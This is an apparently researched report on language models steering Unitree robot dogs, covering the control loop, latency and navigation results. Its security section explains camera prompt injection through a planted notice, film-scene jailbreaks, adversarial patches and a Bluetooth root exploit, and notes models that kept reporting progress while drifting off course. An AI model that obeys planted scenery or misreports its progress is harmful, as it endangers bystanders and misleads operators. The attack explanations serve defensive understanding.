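# Language models driving robot dogs through the camera, and the security of robots run by AI

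## Robot dogs, language models and the four kinds of attack

A robot dog is a four-legged walking robot that companies sell ready-made. A language model that takes images as well as text can drive one by looking through its camera and choosing where it walks. This already works for walking, looking around and finding things. In *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026), a legged robot walked 10.1 km of Alpine trail with such a model judging the ground ahead, and it managed without human help for 96.7% of the time. Delicate movement is not dependable yet. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could connect to a robot dog's sensors and pick out a beach ball, but its attempts to knock the ball back to the start were clumsy and failed. Attackers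 can also mislead a robot through its camera, and anyone with a printer can put up a sign for it to see. When Miki and colleagues put a road-work sign beside a path, their robot left the path for the grass, as they had hoped.

Engineers call this kind of system embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Its security depends on the machine as much as on the model.

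### The robot and its price

The Go2, from the Chinese company Unitree, stands 40 cm high and 70 cm long and weighs about 15 kg. It is much cheaper than Spot, an industrial robot dog from the American company Boston Dynamics. iFixit's *Unitree Go2 Is A Relatively Affordable Robot Dog. But Is It Repairable?* gives Spot's starting price as $75,000, while Unitree's *New Creature of Embodied AI*, the Go2's product page, gave a starting price of $1,600 in April 2026. American buyers who go through a reseller pay more, as the prices on RobotLAB's *Unitree Go2 Quadruped Robot* show.

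| Version | Unitree, April 2026 | RobotLAB, November 2026 | Open to the owner's own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | $1,600 | $2,350 | No |
| Pro | $2,800 | $3,750 | No |
| X | $4,500 | $5,990 | Sources differ |
| EDU | On request | From $11,190 | Yes |

Both sets of prices leave out tax and freight, and Unitree's own shop put shipping at $399 to $1,000.

The last column matters most for anyone who wants to connect a language model. A program needs a software development kit (SDK), a library for reading the robot's sensors and sending it orders. Wei and Izairi (2024), in *Go2 Robot Dog*, a guide from the distributor Weston Robot, mark only the EDU as open to such programming. In December 2026, Unitree also directed customers who needed programming or an SDK to its sales team to buy an EDU, on a shop page titled *Fees for technical services product premium Supplementary postage private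 link*. However, the seller 4gltemall advertises the X with SDK access in *Unitree Go2 X Robot Dog*. Anyone buying an X to use with a language model should probably get that access confirmed in writing.

All versions carry a wide-angle camera and a lidar, a sensor that uses laser light to measure the shape and distance of surrounding objects. The lidar covers a hemisphere around the robot and detects objects as close as 5 cm. It registers a printed sign as a flat board, so only the camera can capture the writing. The Pro and more expensive versions have an eight-core processor for the robot's own functions. An EDU can also carry an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI models, rated at 40 to 100 trillion operations a second.

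Even so, the driving model (the language model whose outputs determine what the robot does next) often runs on a remote computer, so the robot depends on a network connection. In the robot trials of *Dual-Anchoring* (2026), a Go2 with an extra camera streamed its pictures to a remote server, where a model chose the next move for the robot to carry out. Miki and colleagues used a commercial cloud model for their field trials.

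People can drive the Go2 without a language model, using either a phone app or a hand-held radio controller. The app shows the camera picture and builds maps from the lidar. The controller comes with the EDU and costs extra on the Air and Pro. Wei and Izairi describe several ways for the phone to connect to the robot. It can join a Wi-Fi hotspot that the robot broadcasts, share a local network with it, or reach it from far away over the internet, in some versions through the robot's own 4G connection. The robot also has Bluetooth. A stranger can try to connect through any of these links.

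### Who uses them, and what can go wrong

Unitree sold 33,294 robot dogs from 2023 to 2025, according to the company prospectus cited in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Roughly 80% of its robot dogs went to research, education and consumers, and the rest to industrial work such as inspection and firefighting, according to Chen's *Unitree Technology plans IPO filing in Q4*. Since May 2026, people in Beijing have been able to order a Go2 at the company's shop on a central shopping street (Beijing Municipal Government, *Say Hi to Robot Buddies!*, 2026). Police use is smaller but more sensitive. Nottinghamshire police in Britain had begun testing a Go2 by September 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

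Unitree also makes humanoid robots, which share much of their software with its dogs. IEEE Spectrum reported that a single flaw in the Bluetooth set-up procedure affected the Go2 and the larger B2 dogs, as well as the G1 and H1 humanoids. So a weakness found in a $1,600 dog may well exist in a humanoid with hands. Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids over the same three years, nearly all of them in 2025.

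Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that security researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Unitree's robots may also be unusually insecure. But a maker whose robots cost $75,000 gets less of this attention, so a shorter list of known flaws is weak evidence of better security.

A hijacked robot dog could hurt someone by running into them. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) calculates that a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres per second carries about 225 joules (half the mass times the speed squared), enough to injure a person severely. A 15 kg Go2 at its rated 3.7 metres per second carries about 100 joules, still enough to deal a hard blow to the shins or to a small child. Robot dogs can also lose their balance. A wheeled robot that loses its signal can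 stop where it is, but a walking robot has to correct its balance between 100 and 1,000 times a second. Sabouri points out that a delay of 50 milliseconds on a staircase can make it miss a step and fall.

### The model and the software around it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. It typically divides a picture into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers. It converts the words of its instructions into similar lists, processes everything together, and produces an answer one fragment of text at a time. This lets it describe a scene, judge that a puddle looks deep, or read a notice on a wall. Words in the picture and words from the owner therefore end up in the same stream of numbers, and only training inclines the model to treat the owner's words as orders and the words in the picture as part of the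 scene.

On its own, the model only writes text. It becomes an agent when a program calls it repeatedly, carries out the action it picks, and passes back the result. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides such a robot into a planner (the language model), a translation step that turns the plan into commands, the hardware that executes them, and a feedback loop that returns sensor observations to the planner. Engineers call the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and moving the control loop. These robots are attractive because they are flexible. In an example from the Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a robot told to clean up a spill in a kitchen can work out a plan for a room that no programmer described to it. The same flexibility makes it hard to list in advance everything the robot might do.

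The driving model usually issues a motion command, a high-level order such as "forward at 0.5 metres per second", rather than moving the legs directly. The robot's built-in software, called the locomotion controller, turns the command into joint movements and keeps the robot upright. It can do this even when the command is a bad one. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a team ordered a robot dog forward at one metre per second for five seconds when a table full of colleagues was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot.

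Middleware connects these parts. It is the messaging software through which a robot's programs exchange sensor data and commands. ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software, normally runs on a messaging standard called DDS. In both, one program publishes data, such as camera pictures, under an agreed name, and any program that subscribes to that name receives it. Commands can travel in the same way, and Unitree's developer documentation for the G1 humanoid describes its SDK as a layer on top of DDS. The notes in the University of Southampton's *ros control* list ready-made actions that a program can request from a Go2 through ROS, including standing up, lying down, and locking all the joints as an emergency stop. This design is convenient for researchers, but an intruder who can publish messages may be able to command the robot without deceiving the model, unless the operator has switched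 on the checks that verify the sender.

### Four attacks on one patrol

Suppose a Go2 patrols a warehouse at night, controlled by a VLM that receives images from its camera. The robot follows a set route, answers staff who speak to it, and reports anything unusual. An intruder wants the robot out of the way.

The cheapest method uses a sheet of paper. The intruder tapes up a notice, worded as though it came from the management, telling the robot to go and wait in another part of the building. When the dog comes round the corner, the model reads the notice in the camera image and the robot leaves its route. This is prompt injection, in which text planted in the data a model reads is treated by the model as an instruction. When the text is placed where the robot's camera will see it, the attack is called camera prompt injection. It is hard to fix partly because the system is working as designed.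 A robot that ignored all writing would be safe from the notice but would also miss genuine warnings.

A jailbreak is a request from the user worded so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, someone within earshot might openly ask the dog to corner a night worker and keep her from the exit, and the model refuses. If the person then presents the request as a scene in a film and the model complies, the second request is a jailbreak. A jailbroken chatbot only has to produce harmful text, but a robot's model must also produce a command that the machine can carry out, as Huang and colleagues stress. Many tricks that work on chatbots fail on robots because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that the robot does not have.

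An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, with no written message, computed to make a vision model err. To a person it may look like coloured noise. The intruder wears one on his jacket, and the model reports an empty aisle even though the dog's camera is pointed straight at him. The attacker starts with an arbitrary image, tests how the vision model responds, changes the image slightly to increase the error, and repeats this many times. This takes computing power and works best with a copy of the model or a closely related one.

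The last kind of attack is the software exploit, which uses a flaw in the robot's ordinary programs. An intruder with a laptop in a van outside can connect over Bluetooth and gain root access, meaning full control of the operating system. He can then switch off the camera or walk the dog out of the door. According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the researcher Olivier Laflamme took full control of a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, from Bluetooth range without a password. An exploit doesn't involve the language model, so it works equally well on a robot without one.

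| Attack | What the attacker must have | Which part is fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Camera prompt injection | A spot in the camera's view, and readable words | The driving model, which takes scenery for orders |
| Jailbreak | A voice, or a way to type to the robot | The driving model's trained refusals |
| Adversarial patch | Computing power beforehand, then a spot in the camera's view | The model's recognition of what is in the picture |
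| Software exploit | Radio or network range, and a known flaw | The radio, network or operating software |

The four kinds of attack can overlap. A notice on a wall can carry the wording of a jailbreak, and an intruder with root access can feed the model false pictures. Distinguishing them is still useful because a fix for one may not stop the others. For example, a software update that closes the Bluetooth flaw does not protect the model against a printed notice.

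Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. Huang and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker can see the whole system, including the model's internal numbers, and black-box if he can only interact with it from outside. Grey-box attackers know part of it, such as which model the robot uses. White-box attacks show the worst case but are the least realistic. Putting up the notice in the warehouse takes no inside knowledge, while making a patch usually takes some.

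### Measuring how often an attack works

Researchers measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the robot or model does what the attacker wanted. If a dog passes the notice ten times and leaves its route on eight, the rate is 80%. With only ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94% (a 95% confidence interval). Experiments on real robots are slow, so samples this small are common.

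Any such figure depends on what the researchers counted as success. Huang and colleagues describe cases in which a model refuses a request in words but still produces the command. These count as successful attacks only if the researcher scores the robot's movements rather than the model's words. It also helps to know how often the robot goes wrong when nobody is attacking it. On the Alpine hike, Miki and colleagues' robot walked into a fence even though the model had identified a fence in the picture. Without a comparison run, an experimenter testing malicious signs might have blamed the collision on one.

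An attack's success rate on one model is a poor guide to its success rate on another, because models differ in how well they read small or slanted writing and in what their developers trained them to ignore. Miki and colleagues found that freely downloadable models were worse than the leading commercial ones at connecting a sign's instruction to the right physical object. The same planted sign could therefore fail on a weaker model and succeed on a stronger one that can interpret it, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer and may be less safe.

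The figure also depends on the task. An order to move forward is harmless in an open hall but dangerous at the top of a staircase, so an attack that produces it every time might do damage in one building and none in another. Repetition raises the chance that an attack succeeds at least once. Suppose a sign misleads the model in 5% of the pictures it receives, and it receives twenty while the dog walks past. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Consecutive pictures resemble each other, so the outcomes are not independent, but a rate per picture still differs from a rate per patrol, and papers report both.

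Sabouri similarly warns that the success rates in the robot-dog survey come from controlled conditions and need checking in each domain. Only 15 of the survey's sources ran tests on four-legged robots. Another 74 came from related fields such as self-driving cars and drones, where the cameras sit at a different height and the machines don't have to balance on four legs.

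## How a camera image becomes a footstep

When a language model drives a robot dog, each turn of the control loop starts with a camera picture and ends with a movement. *One Agent to Guide Them All* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, GTA, which connects a Unitree Go2 to GPT-5.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no special training in navigation. The robot follows written directions, such as entering a room, turning left and stopping at a red ladder. In 50 trials on each of three machines (the Go2, a wheeled robot and a drone), GTA succeeded 40% to 42% of the time.

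### One turn of the control loop

The process starts with a picture from the robot's camera. In *Robot Visual Inspection Agent Utilizing Unitree Go2 and G1* (2026), engineers at the Japanese IT company Classmethod fetched pictures from the Go2's built-in camera through Unitree's SDK. Each was a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel JPEG, a compressed format that loses some fine detail but makes files small enough to send quickly. The engineers' first program opened a new connection to the robot for every picture, so pictures arrived every three to four seconds instead of every second as intended. Keeping the connection open cut the gap to about a second. Their system only advised a human operator, but a model steering by the slower pictures would have reacted to things the robot had already passed.

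Many systems then shrink the picture to save time and money. Miki and colleagues, whose robot hiked in the Alps, reduced theirs to 640 by 427 pixels. Shrinking a Go2 picture to that size would reduce a letter's width from 15 pixels to five, which is hard for anyone to read. To avoid missing signs, Miki and colleagues ran a separate sign detector. Whenever it found a sign, the robot paused and the program sent the model a close-up along with the main picture. This helps with genuine warnings, but it also means the model gets a close-up of any planted sign the detector finds.

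Next, a program assembles the prompt, which is everything the model receives for one decision. GTA's prompt contains four camera views, an overhead map, the operator's directions, a checklist of the parts already done, warnings (for example, that the robot is going in circles) and a log of up to 20 recent steps. It also specifies the answer's format. In simulation, removing the camera views lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points, and removing the map lowered it by 5. A model can still lose its place in the directions. *Dual-Anchoring* describes a simulated run in which a model was told to go to the end of a hallway and turn left, but turned at an earlier opening.

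The model answers in a fixed format, usually JSON, which labels each value so that a program can read it. GTA's model selects one of the four views and a point in it, on a grid numbered from 0 to 1,000. A correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. In *Structure over Reasoning* (2026), a small model guiding a Go2 could recognise the object named in the directions but could not locate it, and it gave the same distance estimate every time. Classmethod's engineers traced some false alarms to a model that had copied example text from its prompt.

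A program then extracts the values from the model's answer and converts them into a motion command. GTA draws a line from the camera through the chosen point until it meets a surface in its three-dimensional map. That spot becomes the next waypoint, and ordinary planning software steers the robot towards it. If the map is wrong, the robot can go to the wrong place even if the model chose a sensible point.

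For a Go2, the resulting command is typically a forward speed and a turning speed. The University of Southampton warns its users that the robot moves as soon as a program publishes a command, so small programming errors matter. For example, a program that sends the turning speed in degrees per second instead of radians per second commands a turn 57 times too fast.

The locomotion controller then moves the robot's joints. According to Miki and colleagues, such controllers typically issue joint commands 50 to 100 times a second. GPT-5.1 took 5.42 seconds on average to answer in GTA, long enough for a controller to issue roughly 270 to 540 joint commands. The controller doesn't identify what the robot is walking on. When Miki and colleagues laid a mannequin across a path, a comparison system that used only the shape of the ground stepped on the mannequin's leg.

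The next picture shows whether the move worked. GTA's model predicts what lies in a given direction, compares the prediction with the next camera image, and sends the robot back if the two disagree. In 100 simulated runs, the full system reached the goal 47% of the time, compared with 31% for a version that never turned back. Much of GTA's success comes from correcting its own mistakes. Someone who can control what the camera sees next may be able to disrupt that correction too.

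### Three ways to divide the work

In the first design, the model chooses every move from live images, as in GTA. An early related system, *CognitiveDog* (2024), used a specially trained model on a Unitree Go1, the Go2's predecessor, with an added gripper. The model worked out which actions and objects would satisfy a loosely worded request. This design handles unexpected situations best because the model checks a new image before every move, but any of those images could also mislead the robot.

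It also relies on a skill that many models lack. Miki and colleagues had a model draw walking routes across 27 photographs by listing points in each picture. Only 67% or 71% of the route lay on safe ground, depending on how they asked, compared with 90% for a straight line to the goal. When the model only named the surfaces and rated their risk, and ordinary software planned the route, the figure rose to 99%.

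Their hiking robot therefore did not let the model steer. Every ten seconds, the model listed what was in view, such as a gravel path or water, and gave each item a risk score from 0 to 1. A second program marked those areas in the picture six times a second, and a third sent speed commands ten times a second. The hikes used an early version of GPT-4 with vision, and current models may be better at drawing routes. Even so, having them rate the ground is probably safer, since a slightly wrong risk score does less harm than a slightly wrong path along a lake.

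In the second design, the model picks from a library of prepared skills. *OpenGo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this on a Go2 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running AI agents. Users send requests through the workplace chat app Feishu. The model receives the request, the available skills and a description of the surroundings, and returns an ordered list of skills with settings such as distance, speed or turning angle.

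Each skill has a fixed program, limits on every setting, and conditions for its use. The software removes unsuitable skills before giving the model the list, checks the robot's state between steps, and can trigger an emergency stop. A language model wrote the skills, but each had to pass a code review and a simulation test before it was added to the library.

The model in *OpenGo* cannot invent a movement or exceed a speed limit, but it can still choose a permitted skill at the wrong moment, such as a backflip beside a child. The skill library had no obstacle-avoidance skill yet. Li, Cao and colleagues measured how quickly the robot responded, not how often it completed a task, so the design's reliability is still unknown. The first use of each skill was the slowest, and gaps between skills made the robot's movement jerky.

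In the third design, the model writes a program that then runs without it. Li, Cao and colleagues cite an earlier system, *Code as Policies*, in which a language model wrote code that called a robot's perception and control software. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, Claude also wrote programs for a robot dog. Such a program can react in a fraction of a second, and a person can read it before the robot moves. But it handles only what its author foresaw, so a program written to follow a yellow line may also follow a yellow hosepipe.

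The three designs differ in when a notice on a wall can do harm. With live control, the notice can affect the robot whenever it is in the camera's view. With a skill library like *OpenGo*'s, the notice's words reach the model only if the description of the surroundings includes them. The notice can't affect a finished program unless the program sends pictures back to a model. But if the model reads the notice while writing the program, any resulting mistake can end up in the code and stay there after someone takes the notice down.

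### Models trained to navigate

Some researchers train an ordinary vision-language model to follow directions by having it practise on many simulated routes. The model in *Dual-Anchoring* can only answer "move forward", "turn left", "turn right" or "stop". After training only in simulation, it drove a Go2 from a remote server. In *DyGeoVLN*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a Go1. Their model marks a target point in the picture, a smaller model plans a smooth path to it, and control software converts the path into commands.

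Training improves results on R2R-CE, a standard test in simulated buildings. *Dual-Anchoring*'s model succeeded in 65.6% of runs and *DyGeoVLN*'s in 60.8%, compared with 48.8% for GTA. A run counts as a success if the robot stops within three metres of the goal, which in a real house could put it in the next room. The task is harder with people around. In a simulation with pedestrians, *DyGeoVLN*'s model reached the goal in 40% of runs and hit something or someone at least once in 38%.

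There is less evidence from real robots. *Dual-Anchoring* shows example walks from its robot trials. *From Routes to Steps* (2026) reports results for a Go2 on nine indoor and outdoor routes, which total 19 successes in 33 attempts. On one laboratory route with 120 words of directions, its model succeeded in three of five attempts, while StreamVLN, an older trained model, failed all five. One advantage of a general-purpose model is that its owner can replace it when a better one comes out. In a smaller simulated test, GTA's success rate rose from 37.2% with the open model Qwen3-VL-235B to 47.2% with GPT-5.1, without retraining.

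Most of these teams mounted a depth camera on the robot, usually an Intel RealSense, which records a distance for every point in the picture. GTA needs those distances to turn a point in a picture into a place on the floor. But the models in *Dual-Anchoring* and *From Routes to Steps* used only the colour picture. Teams may have added a camera partly for convenience, since Classmethod's engineers could not open the Go2's built-in camera like an ordinary USB camera.

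The extra camera also matters for security tests. GTA's camera turned on a motor to look in four directions, and the camera in *Structure over Reasoning* looked in twelve. A robot with such a camera can read a notice beside or behind it that a standard Go2 would miss, so an attack's success rate may differ between the two.

### How far the robot walks on old information

A moving robot always acts on a picture taken somewhere else. Suppose the camera takes a picture at time zero and the resulting command reaches the legs T seconds later. T includes capturing, compressing and sending the picture, waiting for the model, parsing the answer and starting the movement. A robot walking at a steady speed v has meanwhile covered

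blind distance = v × T.

With a three-second delay, the robot moving at 0.5 metres per second walks 1.5 metres on old information, about twice the length of a Go2.

The robot can take longer to respond to something that appears just after the camera takes a picture. If the program takes a new picture only after acting on the last one, a person who steps out at that moment goes unseen for almost three seconds. The robot then needs another three seconds to respond, by which time it has walked nearly three metres.

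Measured delays vary about a hundredfold. Li, Zheng and colleagues timed three models over 100 trials each. *IntentNav* (2026) timed a full decision on a wheeled robot whose model ran on a laptop. *NavJev* (2026) and *NavDecision* (2026) describe navigation systems designed for speed.

| Source | Model or system | Delay per decision | Distance at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.1, over the internet | 5.42 s | 2.7 m |
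| Li, Zheng and colleagues | Small model, run locally | 3.96 s | 2.0 m |
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, over the internet | 3.27 s | 1.6 m |
| *IntentNav* | Model on a laptop, full decision cycle | 1.40 s | 0.7 m |
| *NavJev* | Full navigation system | 0.65 s | 0.3 m |
| *NavDecision* | Trained model, time per action | 0.055–0.062 s | 0.03 m |

These distances are mostly underestimates. The figures from GTA and *NavDecision* include the model's processing time but not delays from the camera and network. *NavDecision* also takes two actions from each picture, so the second relies on an older view than the table implies. The distances use average delays, and some answers take longer. GPT-5.1's delay had a standard deviation of 1.92 seconds, and the robot would walk 3.7 metres while waiting for an answer one standard deviation slower than average. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash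 date from 2025, and newer models may answer faster, or they may take longer because they reason more.

The simplest remedy is to slow down. GTA's robots moved at 0.1 metres per second, which brings GPT-5.1's blind distance down to about half a metre. GTA also requests the next decision while the robot is still walking to the current waypoint. This avoids most pauses, but the next decision then uses a picture taken before the walk. Stopping for every picture removes the blind distance, though people and doors can still move while the robot waits. A separate obstacle check on the robot can stop it sooner, independently of the model.

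Another way to reduce the delay is to have the model write less. *Fast closed-loop STEM navigation using vision-language models with typed decisions* (2026) measured this on an electron microscope that a model steered from its images. The model took 0.13 to 0.21 seconds when it output only its choice. Writing the answer in a structured format took up to 3.1 times as long, and reasoning in words first took 21 to 397 times as long without reliably improving the results. Using a model with 2 billion parameters instead of 32 billion cut the delay from 0.21 to 0.07 seconds but lowered success on one task from 91% to 9%.

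Delay affects attackers as well. A robot that has no sign detector and consults its model every ten seconds may walk past an attacker's sign without reading it. But if the model does read the sign, the robot can walk several metres on one bad answer before the next picture allows a correction.

### Orders and scenery in one input

All these designs give the model its orders and its information about the world together. GTA's model receives only a prompt, which contains the operator's directions, the robot's log and any writing on the walls. *OpenGo* gives its model the user's instruction along with a description of the scene.

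Ordinary software usually keeps instructions and data apart. A program that reads a temperature sensor treats whatever arrives as a temperature, even if someone has tampered with the sensor. A language model receives both in one input, with no fixed separation between them. A developer can put the operator's instructions under a heading and add that writing in the pictures is only scenery, but the heading and the note are just more text in that input.

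A written sign in the camera's view can change where the robot steps. Miki and colleagues laid wooden pallets across grass, and their robot walked on both. When they put a sign on a pallet telling walkers to keep off, the robot used only the grass. When they put warning signs on the grass instead, it used only the pallets. The robot's builders wrote these signs, but the model could not have distinguished them from a stranger's.

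The robot's memory can make it even harder to tell where words in the prompt came from. After each picture, Miki and colleagues' model writes a short summary of the situation, and the program adds the last three summaries to the next prompt. GTA's log works similarly. If a summary repeats the words on a sign, they appear in later prompts as the model's own notes, possibly after the sign is out of view.

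Later steps cannot identify the source of an instruction either. GTA's parser receives a view number and a point in that view, and these values would look the same whether the model had followed the operator's directions or a stranger's notice.

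## What language models have done with robots, and where they failed

Language models can now write working software for a robot dog far faster than people who are new to robots. They do worse when they steer the dog using its camera images, mainly because they lose track of where it is. Much of the evidence on robot dogs comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how its Claude models are perceived, although it has published many of their failures.

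### Project Fetch with two human teams

In August 2025, Ilie and colleagues gave eight Anthropic researchers and engineers one day to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. None had much experience with robots. They were randomly split into two teams of four, one with access to Claude and one with only the internet.

The day had three stages. Both teams first used the manufacturer's handheld controller to make the robot dog bring a ball back to a patch of fake grass. They then connected their own computers to the dog's camera and lidar and wrote a program to drive it without the controller. In the last stage, the program had to find and fetch the ball with nobody steering.

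The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the four programming tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Neither team reached the final goal. The dog programmed with Claude's help could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but could not bring it back.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to do this, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method, and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint, which probably narrowed the gap between the teams. One member of that team then worked on the lidar until late in the day.

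Once it had camera pictures, the team without Claude was faster at writing a program to drive the dog and at plotting where the dog had been. Its driving program was harder to use, though, because it showed occasional still pictures while the other team's showed live video. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects such as a controller that took orders in ordinary English. At one point its plotting program was nearly right, with only the coordinates flipped, but the team dropped it for a different method, failed with that, then came back and fixed the flip.

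This was a single comparison between two teams. If the draw put the better programmers on the team with Claude, that alone could have produced similar results. All eight people also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it had just lost a familiar tool, and several said how strange that felt. Ilie and colleagues expect a smaller gap among people less used to AI. Claude plausibly helped, since the observers could see exactly where the other team got stuck, but the twofold difference in speed is much less certain.

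### Claude on its own

Before the 2025 event, the organisers tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, could do the tasks alone, but it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. In June 2026, Ilie and colleagues published results from a second phase with Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. In each of three trials, a researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task, while Opus 4.7 did the rest.

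| | Four tasks finished by everyone | Five tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 min | Not all finished | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 min | 264 min | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 min 35 s | 12 min 7 s | 1,045 |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without Claude. Much of its code worked the first time. It chose an outdated method for recognising objects but found a way around the problem. That choice probably explains why it took much longer to detect the ball in one trial than in the others. Its times otherwise varied little.

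These ratios compare a model with beginners on their first day. The eight people would presumably be much quicker on a second attempt, and a robotics engineer would have been quicker than they were. The researchers also left out the tasks that needed the hand-held controller. They confirmed that a person could retrieve the ball with the driving program Opus 4.7 wrote, but didn't time it.

Even so, connecting to an unfamiliar robot became much faster in under a year. It took a team of capable programmers half a day in 2025, and a model a few minutes in 2026. This is convenient for owners, but it also means that an intruder who gets access to someone else's robot may no longer need to know much about robots to use it.

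### Why the ball did not come back

Opus 4.7 got the dog behind the ball and lined it up with the starting point, but its pushes were poorly controlled and the ball went astray. A ball keeps moving after the robot has touched it, so a small error in the push soon becomes a large one. Suppose the dog walks straight towards the starting point and its nose touches a smooth ball of radius r at a distance d to one side of the centre. The ball rolls off at an angle θ to the intended line, where

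sin θ = d / r.

If the dog pushes a 40 cm wide ball 5 cm off centre, the ball rolls about 14 degrees off course and is 75 cm to one side after three metres. The dog then has to walk round it and push again from a new angle, which introduces another error.

People using the hand-held controller managed this after some practice, by watching how each push moved the ball and adjusting the next one. A program can do the same if its author has built in that correction, and one Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could do it too, given more time and better supporting software. Asking a language model about every push would be harder, because with the delay of about five seconds that GPT-5.1 showed in navigation, the model would be judging the ball by where it had been five seconds earlier.

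In Project Fetch, Opus 4.7 wrote a ball detector and a control program, which then ran without the model. The project therefore tests how well a model writes robot programs more than how well it steers a robot.

The two skills may be starting to merge. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) describes a robot that pressed a lift button while controlled by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026. Sending every movement through the model was slow, but during the experiments the model wrote, without being asked, a short program that adjusted the robot's movements from camera feedback. Records from earlier simulated attempts also roughly halved the average time in 12 trials on the real robot. A robot dog might work the same way, with the model writing a fast routine for the ball and taking over only when the routine fails. Nobody in Project Fetch tried this with a newer model.

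### Steering from live pictures

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested steering directly in *Claude plays robotics*, giving twelve models from several companies control of simulated robots and running some of the tests on a real Go2. For navigation, the model sent forward, sideways and turning speeds to a ready-made walking controller and received a picture from the front camera at intervals. The eleven simulated tasks included searching a walled arena, getting through a maze and walking back to the start from memory.

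The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 across the eleven tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 38 to 40, depending on how much it reasoned before answering. The score gives credit for partial progress, so it isn't a success rate. Newer models were not better at everything. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn. But when invisible walls blocked the way to a goal, it scored 3%, while Opus 4.6 scored 15%.

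The models' main weakness was keeping track of the robot's position and direction. Berman and colleagues tried adding a depth map or a crosshair to the picture, and showing the robot from behind. The most reliable help was a line of text giving the robot's heading in degrees, which raised the score of every model and setting they tried it with. The models could learn a short L-shaped route from a map after a few practice runs, but on a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 reached the end once, even after twenty practice runs.

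The real Go2 had similar trouble. In one test it started about 7.6 metres from an overturned table marked with a large blue X, facing the other way, and had to walk to within a metre of it. The models generally turned the dog until the table came into view and then walked it forward, but many stopped too early. Some older models let the dog drift to one side and kept reporting progress while it got further from the table. In another test the dog had to walk one lap of an office corridor, which a person new to the building could do easily, and every model failed. They walked the dog past openings, turned it again when it had already turned, or sent it back the way it had come. Berman and colleagues ran too few real trials to give success rates.

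Controlling the legs directly would be far harder. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a robot in real time needs about 83 decisions a second, and the models made 0.2 to 0.4. Their simulations of direct joint control had to pause while the model answered. GPT-6 Astra did not close this gap. When it took over a four-legged robot's gait at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only about five seconds, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网.

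### Asking less of the model

One way to deal with models getting lost is to have other software do more of the navigating. *Structure over Reasoning* took this approach in October 2026 with Qwen3-VL-4B, a model small enough to run on a good gaming computer. At each step, the model rated how likely the goal was to lie in each of twelve directions and judged whether the robot had arrived. When the instructions described a route, it could also suggest the next part to follow. Ordinary software kept the map, chose the moves and rejected doubtful decisions to stop.

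The researchers ran 50 episodes on a real Go2, 25 with detailed route directions and 25 with only a description of the destination. They compared their system with two others that used the same small model but let it make the decisions.

| System on the Go2 | Detailed route | Destination only |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides, text record of the trip | 20% | 32% |
| Model decides, map-like record of the trip | 24% | 32% |
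| Model answers narrow questions | 36% | 44% |

The lead over the better rival is only three successes in each column. With 25 episodes, a measured rate of 36% is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 55%, so the robot trials alone cannot establish which system is best. All three systems failed more often than they succeeded in these trials.

The simulated tests are more informative. The researchers tried thirteen ways of handing more of the navigation back to the model, and none reliably helped. Eleven changed the success rate by less than seven points, which is how much two identical runs could differ. The other two clearly lowered it. Doubling the amount of reasoning allowed lowered it by 10 points, and having the model follow the directions one landmark at a time lowered it by 12. When the software prompted the model to pick which unexplored area the route led to, the model's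 choices were close to random. Longer reasoning only let it finish more of these answers, so near-random choices steered the robot more often.

The model's decisions about when to stop were also unreliable. In simulation, a version that never stopped early came within three metres of the goal in 77% of runs but was still there at the end in only 21%. The model cast 31% of its votes to stop within three metres of the goal. The full system compared each vote with the evidence from places the robot had already visited, and could send the robot back to the best of them. This doubled the success rate to 42%.

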